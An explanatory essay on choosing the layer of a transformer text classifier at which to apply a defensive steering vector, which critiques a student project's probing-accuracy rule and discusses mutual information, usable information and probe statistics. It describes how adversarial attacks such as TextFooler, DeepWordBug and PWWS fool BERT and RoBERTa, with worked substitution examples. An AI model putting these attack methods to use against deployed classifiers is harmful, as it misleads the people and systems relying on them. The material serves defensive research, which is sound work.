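# Choosing a transformer classifier's layer for a steering vector by probing accuracy

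## The procedure and the argument behind it

Steering changes a neural network's output without retraining the network. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input, and the last list determines the output. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to one of the intermediate lists, and the remaining layers compute from the result. Most research on steering concerns language models that write text, but steering might also help defend text classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews. If someone has altered a text so that the classifier gets it wrong, subtracting the right vector from an intermediate list might restore the correct label.

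A transformer classifier may have a dozen or more layers, and the defender has to pick one for the steering vector. One method is to train a simple detector, or probe, on each layer's activations to tell altered texts from unaltered ones. The defender then computes the steering vector at the layer where the probe is most accurate and subtracts it there. This method takes little compute and sounds like common sense, but it rests on several assumptions about what a probe's accuracy means, any one of which can fail even if the others hold.

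### How a transformer classifier reaches a decision

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the transformer looks up a vector for each. In BERT, a widely used transformer for reading text, and in its relatives, the tokenizer also adds a classification token at the start. This token doesn't represent a word, but is meant to collect the information from the whole text that is used to classify it.

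The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. Each position can therefore draw on context from the entire sequence at once, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Residual connections add each block's output to its input vector.

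A token's hidden state at a layer is its vector after that layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's input vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. They had generative models in mind. BERT also rescales the running sum after every block, but the definition is close enough. It follows that hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a vector computed at one layer can, at least arithmetically, be added at any other. Anything added at a layer also enters the sum that later layers receive, though the outputs of those layers change in response and may amplify or cancel it.

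BERT's common size has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) describes how it becomes a classifier. An output head takes the classification token's final hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class, and converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts the head and all the layers beneath it together by training on labelled examples. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design but retuned its initial training after finding that the original was badly undertrained. RoBERTa is the most important model in what follows.

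Some classifiers pool several vectors, by averaging them or taking the maximum over them, instead of relying on one. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tests pooling across tokens and across the last few layers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the reason to try this is that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that the final classification vector discards. So a middle layer may well contain information that never reaches the output head.

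### Adversarial texts

An adversarial text is one that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, express this as two conditions. The classifier's prediction for the altered text, F(X′), must differ from its prediction for the original, F(X), and a similarity score between X′ and X must stay above a set threshold. Their attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label with its confidence score, but knows nothing about the model's parameters.

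Their attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. It first ranks the words by how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls when each one is deleted. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that have a different part of speech or shift the meaning of the text too far. If any remaining candidates flip the prediction, the attack uses the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. In the film-review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's prediction changed.

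On such review sentences the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while altering 16.7% of the words, roughly three in a sentence of twenty. Much of that drop depends on the ranking, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues altered the same share of words, chosen at random. They also had people label a mix of original and altered review sentences, using examples made against a different, older type of network. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases. The disagreements are a reminder that some "adversarial" inputs have changed their meaning for human readers too, and it is unclear what a corrected prediction would be for those inputs.

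DeepWordBug, introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, makes typing errors instead. It also ranks the words first, by comparing the classifier's output with and without each one. It then swaps two neighbouring letters in the important words, or substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter, so "Team" may become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". In "this film has a special place in my heart", the last word becomes "herat". A person can still read the sentence, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary has no entry for "herat" and uses a generic vector for unknown words, which may be far from the vector for "heart". The attack reduced the accuracy of one word-based network by 68% on average. RoBERTa has no unknown-word entry, but its tokenizer breaks a misspelling into small fragments that rarely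 appeared in that order in its training data, which probably does similar harm.

Neither attack is new, but the problem persists in newer models. *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the vulnerability of pretrained language models to such attacks.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on the hidden states of one layer while the model stays fixed. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability, for example that the input is adversarial. Probing accuracy is the share of held-out inputs (those not used to train the probe) that the probe labels correctly. With equal numbers of adversarial and benign inputs, guessing gives 50%. The weights form a direction, and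 the weighted total measures how far along it a hidden state lies.

The usual recipe for a steering vector is simpler still and involves no training. *Selective Steering* (2026) gives the formula: at layer k, average the hidden states of the inputs that have some property, average those of the inputs that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. For the defence this reads

v(k) = mean hidden state of adversarial inputs at layer k − mean hidden state of benign inputs at layer k.

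The defender corrects an attacked input by replacing its hidden state h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the correction. *TopoSteer* (2026) describes the mean difference as standard practice for steering language models, partly because extracting it requires no tuning.

The strength does need tuning, as an early use of the term "steering vector" shows. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that each made GPT-2, a small generative model, reproduce a particular sentence. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" left the output unchanged at strength 0.5 or 1.0, but at 1.5 the output became "the desserts were very tasty". When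 they steered from positive to negative, strength 1.5 produced a garbled sentence that repeated "bitter", and only 2.0 gave a clean result.

### The 2024 project

The layer rule appears in *Harnessing Internal Representations*, a student project from spring 2024 that was posted on a course blog and has not been peer reviewed. Its results deserve the same weight as those of any promising class project. It is still worth reading closely because the students explain why they chose the rule, which people who follow similar rules often don't do.

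Their classifier was RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They attacked it with TextFooler and DeepWordBug to obtain adversarial inputs. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to tell adversarial inputs from benign ones, with two other models as controls. Some layers did clearly better than others, and the probe reached about 80% accuracy at the best one. A separate RoBERTa model trained to make the same distinction from the text alone scored lower.

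The students computed the mean difference at the best layer. They report that adding it to benign inputs could make those inputs fool the classifier, though they ran only preliminary checks and give no figure. To test the defence, they subtracted the vector from 50 new TextFooler inputs that had not been used to compute it. They report that almost 80% turned from adversarial to benign, but this success rate needs a baseline for comparison. The students concluded that the method would work for any model and against any attack, using a fraction of the compute needed by defences that run a second network as a detector. Subtracting a vector does take very little compute, but the claim of generality rests on one classifier and, for the defence, one attack.

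The text doesn't give the number of the chosen layer, so a reader can't tell whether it was near the input, near the output or in between. It also gives no steering results for any other layer. With a repair rate of 80% at the layer with the highest probing accuracy, the rule could therefore be excellent, irrelevant because every layer does about as well, or harmful because some other layer reaches 95%.

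The text also does not break down the results for the 50 inputs by original label. An attacked positive review has to move back towards "positive" and a negative one towards "negative", but the defence subtracts the same vector from both. An overall rate of 80% could therefore combine near-perfect repair for one label with poor repair for the other. The text does not give the effect on benign inputs either. Subtracting the vector from every input risks breaking correct predictions, while subtracting it only from inputs the probe flags relies on a detector that is wrong about one time in five.

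### The argument in five premises

The students' reasoning starts from the idea that adversarial inputs are not random and have something in common, which they call adversarial information. The layer with the highest probing accuracy should contain the most of it. Averaging over many inputs should cancel everything irrelevant, and since the two sets differ only in being adversarial or benign, the difference of the averages should be that information and nothing else. If adding it makes a benign input adversarial, then subtracting it should do the reverse. With its unspoken steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

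1. Adversarial inputs share a property that the hidden states encode.
2. Probing accuracy measures how much of that property a layer holds.
3. The classifier's error depends on that property.
4. The mean difference isolates it.
5. Subtracting the vector at that layer corrects the decision.

As evidence for the shared property, the students cite research on adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a chatbot's prompt. The analogy is loose, because a suffix adds foreign material at a known place, whereas TextFooler changes different words in every text and the result still reads as ordinary English. A somewhat closer parallel comes from work on images. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* studies CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. When the researchers applied various transformations to adversarial images, the images' internal features consistently shifted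 along one dominant direction, while those of clean images scattered. The researchers hypothesize that this direction points back towards the correct class, and they built a defence on it. The project's own probe is also evidence, because it could hardly reach 80% if the two sets did not differ. But the probe's accuracy does not show what the property is. It might be the presence of unusual synonyms or a sign that the classifier is making a mistake, and the later premises require something closer to the second.

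The students' choice of layer depends on treating probe accuracy as a measure of how much information a layer contains. Suppose that a probe scores 80% at one layer and 74% at another. The students would conclude that the first layer contains more adversarial information, but the gap could also mean that a logistic regression can use the information more easily there. Their comparison with the separate RoBERTa points towards the second reading. Once the classifier is fixed, the text determines every hidden state, so the text contains at least as much information about the attack as any layer does. Yet the RoBERTa detector, which worked from the text, did worse.

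The argument relies on a premise the post never states, that the classifier's error depends on what the probe detects. The premise is plausible because changing the words flipped the prediction, so something in the altered hidden states must be responsible for the error. But changing the words has many effects at once, and a probe trained to separate the two sets will use whichever effects separate them best. Those effects may have no influence on the label.

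The claim that the mean difference isolates the property is common in work on steering. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) states generally that the difference of means picks out the direction most associated with the target behaviour and reduces the influence of the model's general biases. The claim depends on two conditions. The first is that a single vector can represent many cases. If each adversarial input has its benign original in the other set, the mean difference is exactly the average displacement from original to altered text. According to *TopoSteer*, mean-difference steering presumes that this average faithfully represents every pair's displacement. If the displacements point in very different directions, their average can resemble none of them.

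The other condition is that the adversarial and benign sets differ in no other way. The students assume this outright, but only successful attacks enter the adversarial set, and success can depend on a text's label. When Jin and colleagues attacked a fake-news classifier, they found it easy to make a real article pass for fake and much harder to do the opposite. A set of successful attacks on that classifier would therefore contain mostly real articles. If the benign set were balanced, the difference between the two sets' means would combine the effect of the attack with the difference between real and fake news. The students do not say whether their sentiment data had a similar imbalance. Using the original of each attacked text as its benign counterpart would remove the problem.

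The students infer the correction from symmetry. Subtracting is the arithmetic inverse of adding, but the layers above are not linear, and the two operations start from different states. Adding starts from a typical benign state, while subtracting starts from a state that a particular attack has displaced by its own amount. Subtracting the average amount may therefore fall short of the original state or overshoot it.

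### Reading, extracting and injecting

The rule also combines three decisions. Someone who wants to steer a classifier must choose a layer to read, where a probe best detects whether an input is adversarial; an extraction layer, whose hidden states supply the two means; and an injection layer, where the vector enters the computation. The 2024 project uses the layer with the highest probing accuracy for all three, although they could differ, since hidden states have the same length at every layer. A 12-layer classifier has 144 combinations of extraction and injection layer, and the project reports a steering result for one of them.

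Others also use a probing score to choose where to steer, at least in part. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* computes a direction from safe to harmful texts at every layer of the language model OLMo. It selects layer 15, which has the highest AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen safe one), and uses directions from that layer both as probes and as steering vectors. By contrast, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sweeps all 32 layers of a model by AUROC to decide where to probe, but chooses the steering layers separately. Many practitioners skip the sweep and steer in the middle of the network, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls the standard heuristic.

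The GPT-2 experiments show that where to inject a vector is a separate choice, since some locations steer poorly even with a vector optimized for them. Subramani and colleagues tried several injection locations and fitted a new vector for each. They scored the result by its overlap with the target sentence, where 100 is a perfect match. Scores were 99 to 100 at layers 6 and 7 of 12, but 34 at the input embedding and under 7 just before the output head. These figures do not carry over directly to a sentiment classifier, because reproducing a whole sentence from one vector is far harder than flipping one of two labels, and a well-chosen vector just below a classifier's output head can produce any label.

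With an encoder classifier, the defender must also choose which tokens to change. If the output head takes only the classification token, changing any other token at the last layer has no effect on the decision. The same change a few layers earlier can matter a good deal, because attention in the later layers can carry it to the classification token. The project's text does not specify which tokens received the vector.

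Probing accuracy at layer k depends only on the hidden states at k, which the layers up to k produce. The effect of subtracting a vector at k also depends on the layers above k. The rule therefore uses a measurement of the network up to k to predict how the layers above k will respond. It may still predict well if the classifier bases its decision on the layers where adversarial and benign inputs separate most cleanly, but the definition of a probe doesn't guarantee this.

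## Probing accuracy and the amount of information in a layer

The second premise of *Harnessing Internal Representations* is that probing accuracy measures how much adversarial information a layer holds. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which examines neural networks for tabular data, also treats the performance of a logistic regression probe as an approximation to mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. But by that measure, a layer taken as a whole can't contain more information about an attack than the layers before it. If probing accuracy rises to a peak in the middle of the network, the rise must come from something other than an increase in information.

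### Information cannot grow with depth

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of inputs are adversarial, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given input is adversarial, the same as for a fair coin. Looking at the input's hidden states may reduce it. The mutual information between the label T (adversarial or benign) and the hidden states R is the average reduction:

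I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing R, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing R. The result lies between 0 bits, if the hidden states give no information about the label, and 1 bit, if they always determine it.

According to the data processing inequality, no computation on a representation can increase its information about a label. Each layer of a transformer computes its hidden states only from those of the previous layer, so the states at layer 8 have at most as much information about the label as those at layer 7, and no layer has more than the text itself. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from this observation when they proposed probes as a general tool for studying networks. For example, whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one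 bit of information, which a layer can preserve or lose but not increase. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) proves that a set of layers has exactly as much information as the earliest layer in it, so reading later layers together with that one adds none.

A transformer probably loses very little information with depth, although *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) describes such a loss in a simpler kind of network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. They consider the assumption mild because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. If the assumption holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence about any property of it.

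Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token in generative models where each token attends only to earlier ones. This holds for almost all starting parameters and after any finite amount of ordinary training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. The proof doesn't cover BERT and its relatives, whose tokens attend in both directions, and coarse rounding of the numbers could make the result fail. Within those limits, every layer contains the same amount of information about the prompt.

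All this applies to the complete set of hidden states at a layer, but a probe on a classifier usually reads a single vector, either the classification token's or an average over tokens. A single vector can gain information from one layer to the next. BERT's classification token has the same input vector for every text, so it has no information about an attack until an attention block mixes in the other tokens. *InfoFlow* (2026) models this by listing, for each position, the input positions whose information has reached it. Each list starts with the position itself and grows as attention brings in others. An average can also gain information. Averaging the input vectors mostly erases word order, but in later layers each token's vector depends on its context, and the average can preserve some of that context.

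A rising probing curve could therefore partly reflect information that is still reaching the token the probe reads. This is unlikely to explain a peak at, say, layer 8 of 12, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues is about a single token. If it extends to the classification token, that token's vector identifies the whole text after the first attention block. But the theorem guarantees only that the vectors of two texts differ, and the difference may be too small for a probe trained on a few hundred examples to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for GPT-2, where the hidden states determine the text but it is hard to compute the text from them efficiently.

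### What accuracy measures

Probing accuracy does guarantee a minimum amount of information. By Fano's inequality, a probe with error rate e on two equally common classes guarantees at least 1 − h(e) bits, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For a probe that is right 80% of the time, h(0.2) is about 0.72, so the layer has at least 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. For a probe that is right 74% of the time, the minimum is 0.17 bits. Neither figure is an upper limit, and the layer that scores 74% may have more information than the one that scores 80%.

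One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how certain each answer is. Suppose that, for every input, the hidden state at one layer makes one label or the other 80% likely. The best guess is right 80% of the time, and the information is 0.28 bits. Another layer might determine the label for 60% of inputs and give no information about it for the rest. The best guess is again right 80% of the time, since guessing gets half of the remaining 40% right, but the information is 0.60 bits.

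A probe can also miss information altogether. The standard example is the XOR layout, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Let a hidden state consist of two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The input is adversarial if the numbers have the same sign and benign if they don't. Anyone who sees both numbers knows the label, so the layer has the full bit. But logistic regression can only weight the numbers and add them up, and each number on its own is +1 half the time in both classes. Training on balanced data sets both weights to zero, and the probe scores 50%, the same as guessing. (A straight line that cuts off one corner of the square would get three of the four combinations right, but logistic regression doesn't settle on it.)

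The next layer's feed-forward block can use two units to compute the absolute value of the sum, which is 2 for adversarial inputs and 0 for benign ones. A probe on this value scores 100%, although the layer has added no information.

Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe at each stage of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. The probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 76% after the seventh of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. The layers can't add information about the category that the input lacked, so they must have rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Even an arbitrary rearrangement can help. In a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

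Probing accuracy in ResNet-50 rose almost steadily with depth because the network's output layer is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the final layers to make the categories linearly separable. Training a sentiment classifier does the same for positive and negative reviews, but not for adversarial and benign inputs, so the probing curve for attacks may rise, peak and fall. A peak at layer 8 would mean that logistic regression can separate adversarial from benign inputs most easily at that layer.

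Pimentel and colleagues argue that the way to measure information is to use the best-performing probe available, however complex. A probe's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label) yields a lower bound on mutual information, and a better probe yields a tighter bound. They trained 50 neural-network probes for each of their own estimates and kept the best. Even so, when the task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, their estimates were lower for BERT's vectors than for vectors that ignore context in six of eleven languages. BERT's vectors can't actually contain less information under their assumption about unique vectors, and they attribute the result to limited training data. The students' text-based detector, which did worse than a probe on one hidden layer, is another case of the same paradox. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that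 research on probing should turn to ease of extraction, which they leave to others to define.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They first fix a set V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information about T in R is then

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach with access to R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so encryption leaves the mutual information unchanged, but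 an ordinary reader gets almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. For logistic regression, the XOR layer has 0 bits of usable information and the layer after it has 1. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) adopts the definition for this reason, to compare representations that mutual information cannot separate.

The students could correct their second premise by restating it in terms of usable information: probing accuracy indicates how much adversarial information a linear probe can use. This is arguably closer to what the defence needs. In the XOR layer, both classes have mean zero, so the mean difference is also zero, and a defender who can only add and subtract a vector gains nothing from the full bit that the layer contains. However, the classifier's remaining layers are not logistic regressions, so the information that is easiest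 for the probe to use may not be the easiest for those layers to use.

Accuracy is a rough measure even of how easily a probe can extract information from a layer, because it leaves out the effort needed to reach a good score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. In its setup, Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. She sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total message is short if the probe predicts well after few examples. This is the online version, and a variational version instead counts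 the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, with part-of-speech labels. Probes were about equally accurate at layer 1 (97.5%) and layer 2 (97.3%), but the variational message was 21% longer for layer 2, at 103 kilobits compared with 85. The online messages differed by about as much. The probe's settings also affected message length less than they affected accuracy. A defender could compute the online version with the logistic regression already in use, by training it on growing portions of the data.

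A probe's score depends on the data as well as the layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing the score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction the full input allows. In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and probes tested for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. On a different kind of data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered about the same share of the distance from floor to ceiling, 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score did not indicate a worse representation. This correction does not affect the choice of layer on a single dataset, because all layers share the same floor and ceiling, but it matters for comparing attacks. A probe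 might score 90% on DeepWordBug and 80% on TextFooler simply because typing errors are easier to spot than synonyms.

### Telling the best layer from its neighbours

Even if linear separability is the right thing to measure, probing accuracy estimates it from a limited number of inputs. With 200 test inputs and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, and the scores of several neighbouring layers may well fall inside it.

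Comparing such intervals is too pessimistic because the probes at all layers are tested on the same inputs, and an input that is hard at one layer tends to be hard at the next. A paired comparison uses only the inputs on which two probes disagree. Suppose the probe at layer 8 gets 160 of 200 inputs right and the probe at layer 7 gets 154, a difference of three percentage points. If they disagree on 20 inputs, with layer 8 right on 13 and layer 7 on 7, the lead could easily be chance, since 20 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. If they disagree on only six inputs and layer 8 is right on all six, the corresponding probability is 3%, and the lead is more credible. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. When two layers disagree on a tenth of the inputs, reducing the margin of error on their difference to one percentage point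 takes about 4,000 test inputs. None of these figures include the variation from training the probes on a different sample.

Taking the highest of 12 scores also introduces an upward bias. If all 12 layers had a true accuracy of exactly 80% and independent measurement errors, the highest score would average 84.6%, and chance alone would determine which layer got it. Testing every layer on the same inputs correlates the errors and shrinks the bias; with a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 4.6 points to 2.3. The students' figure of around 80% is the score at their best layer, so it may be somewhat too high. Measuring the chosen layer's accuracy on a separate set of inputs corrects the score but doesn't make the choice of layer any less arbitrary. The defender can measure how arbitrary the choice is by resampling the test inputs many times and counting how often each layer scores highest.

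Near 100%, accuracy stops distinguishing between layers. A better measure there is the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two class means along a line divided by the spread within the classes. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a d′ of 1.7. A d′ of 5 gives 99.4% and a d′ of 8 gives 99.997%. On 200 test inputs, these accuracies differ by about one error, although the classes are 60% further apart relative to their spread.

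### A probing curve at ten depths

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing performance across layers in three language models: LLaMA-3.1-8B (32 layers), Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) and Gemma-3-12B (48 layers). They probed for whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether a factual question was "unknown" to the model, meaning that none of the model's six attempts gave the correct answer. At ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through the network, they recorded the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) of the best of six directions, ranging from a probe-like discriminant to the mean difference. They had chosen to work at a layer about 0.44 of the way through before they ran this sweep.

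| Property | Model | AUROC at 1/8 depth | AUROC at the chosen layer | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.886 | 0.960 (layer 14) | same layer |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.874 | 0.961 (layer 14) | 0.966 (layer 16) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.968 (layer 21) | 0.971 (layer 24) |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.915 | 0.980 (layer 14) | same layer |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.880 | 0.964 (layer 14) | 0.967 (layer 18) |
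| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.831 | 0.978 (layer 21) | same layer |
| "Unknown" | LLaMA | 0.782 | 0.915 (layer 14) | 0.921 (layer 28) |
| "Unknown" | Qwen | 0.764 | 0.945 (layer 14) | 0.948 (layer 18) |
| "Unknown" | Gemma | 0.650 | 0.933 (layer 21) | 0.937 (layer 24) |

The probing curves rise steeply with depth and then flatten. For sentiment in LLaMA, the AUROC climbed from 0.915 to 0.979 by three eighths of the depth and then stayed between 0.963 and 0.980. Across all nine combinations of model and property, the values from three eighths upward varied by less than 0.03, within Sadeghi and Becker's stated limit of 0.04. In every combination, the 95% interval at the chosen layer overlapped the interval at the best layer. The largest gap between the two layers, 0.006, was for "unknown" questions in LLaMA, where layer 14 had an interval of 0.906 to 0.923 and layer 28 had one of 0.913 to 0.929.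 The students' rule would move the steering vector from the middle of the network almost to the end because of that gap.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two layers are equally good, and a paired test might have detected differences between some of them. The truthfulness intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the about seven answers to each question as independent. Sadeghi and Becker also selected the best direction at each layer on one half of the held-out data and measured it on the other. The chosen layer was again within 0.006 of the best one, and the best layer changed only for sentiment in LLaMA. Some of the small differences may therefore be real.

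The differences between layers may also be larger than they look, since AUROC saturates just as accuracy does. AUROC for truthfulness in Gemma rose from 0.947 at three eighths of the depth to 0.971 at half. The formula that Sadeghi and Becker use elsewhere in the paper, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), converts these values to 2.29 and 2.68, an increase of 17%.

The choice of which tokens' hidden states to probe can affect accuracy more than the choice among the upper layers. When Sadeghi and Becker averaged the hidden states over tokens instead of using the last token's, the AUROC for truthfulness fell by 0.007 to 0.016, more than the gap between the chosen layer and the best one in any model. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a similar plateau for a different property, the number of tokens that a model has yet to write. The probe's error fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off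 in the upper third. An earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 most informative, and *How Much is Left?* treats which layer is best as dependent on the experimental setup. A probe on all the layers at once did better than a probe on any single layer.

None of these experiments involved attacked text or an encoder classifier. The students found some layers clearly better than others, and a probe that peaks at 80% leaves more room for differences between layers than one that peaks at an AUROC of 0.96. But if the curve for attacks also flattens, a small test set can't identify its peak. With 200 inputs, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.96 is about 0.014, more than twice the largest gap in the table. The defender could use the probe to rule out the early layers, but would need another criterion to choose among the rest.

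## What the probe detects in adversarial text

The argument's first premise is that adversarial inputs share a property that the hidden states encode. The probe in *Harnessing Internal Representations* must be using some difference between clean and adversarial texts, but that difference need not be the classifier's mistake. An attacked text tends to contain rarer words or misspellings, read less fluently and mean something slightly different from the original. If the attack succeeded, the classifier also gives it a different label.

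### Five differences between the two sets

Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself. PWWS, a synonym attack similar to TextFooler, changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured how much rarer the substitutes were than the words they replaced on SST-2, the dataset that the students used. They compared the logarithms of the words' frequencies in the training data, dividing the difference in means by the spread. The result was 0.9 for PWWS, 1.2 for an attack based on genetic search, and 1.4 when random words were replaced with random synonyms.

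The random swaps cut RoBERTa's accuracy only from 94.9% to 87.2%, while PWWS cut it to 57.4%. The drop in word frequency therefore comes from word swapping itself, and a probe that relies on this drop would flag many altered texts that the classifier still labels correctly.

Attacks also often change a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve it. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and two other attacks on classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. Crowdworkers then rated 100 substitutions per attack, each shown in a short stretch of text. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above "somewhat agree" on whether the meaning was preserved. A text keeps its meaning only if every substitution preserves it, so a text with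 three substitutions has a 0.24³, or about 1.4%, chance of keeping its meaning. Averaging over the actual numbers of substitutions gave about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for the attack that preserved meaning least often.

The workers never rated whole texts, and the multiplication treats substitutions as independent. The estimate is compatible with the 92% agreement that Jin and colleagues found, because their raters judged only whether a review was positive, and a review can stay positive while its meaning changes. But a person might well read "odoriferous" as a criticism, and then a probe that separates the two versions could be responding to a real change in the review. Stricter attacks avoid this problem but succeed less often. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) tried a version of TextFooler with tighter limits on similarity in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*,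 and it succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 SST-2 sentences.

Flipped predictions are one guaranteed difference between the sets, because the adversarial set contains only successful attacks. Suppose three quarters of the attacked texts were originally positive. The classifier then labels three quarters of the adversarial set negative. If the benign set consists of the unaltered originals, the classifier labels three quarters of that set positive. A probe that uses only the predicted sentiment, and labels every "negative" text adversarial, would be right 75% of the time without detecting any sign of an attack. With a balanced benign set, it would be right 62.5% of the time. This shortcut does no better than chance only if both sets contain equal numbers of originally positive and originally negative reviews.

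These differences should be easiest to read at different depths. The following expectations are reasoning from what a layer would need to compute:

| Difference | Expected peak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare substitutes | First few layers | Rarity is a property of the single word and needs no context |
| Misspellings | First few layers, perhaps slightly later | The odd fragments are there from the start, but a network has to combine them to recognize a non-word |
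| Lower fluency | Middle layers | A word is out of place only in relation to its neighbours |
| Changed meaning | Middle to late layers | The meaning of a phrase depends on several words at once |
| Flipped prediction | Last layers | The output head computes the prediction from the last layer |

*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier research finding that BERT's first layers handle phrases, its middle layers handle syntax, and its last layers are specific to the task. Biju and colleagues attached a separate classifier to every layer of a fine-tuned BERT, disturbed the attention blocks in the middle third of the network, and compared each layer's prediction with the network's original one. Predictions from more than two layers disagreed with the original for 52.5% of attacked inputs and 23.1% of authentic ones,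 and the gap was largest in the last few layers. The signal is weak, since these layer-by-layer predictions alone identified attacks on SST-2 with only 65% accuracy.

If the table is roughly right, the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks depends on the mix of differences between clean and adversarial texts in its training data. Adding misspelled texts to a set of synonym attacks could move the peak towards the input without any change to the classifier.

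### Control tasks and untrained models

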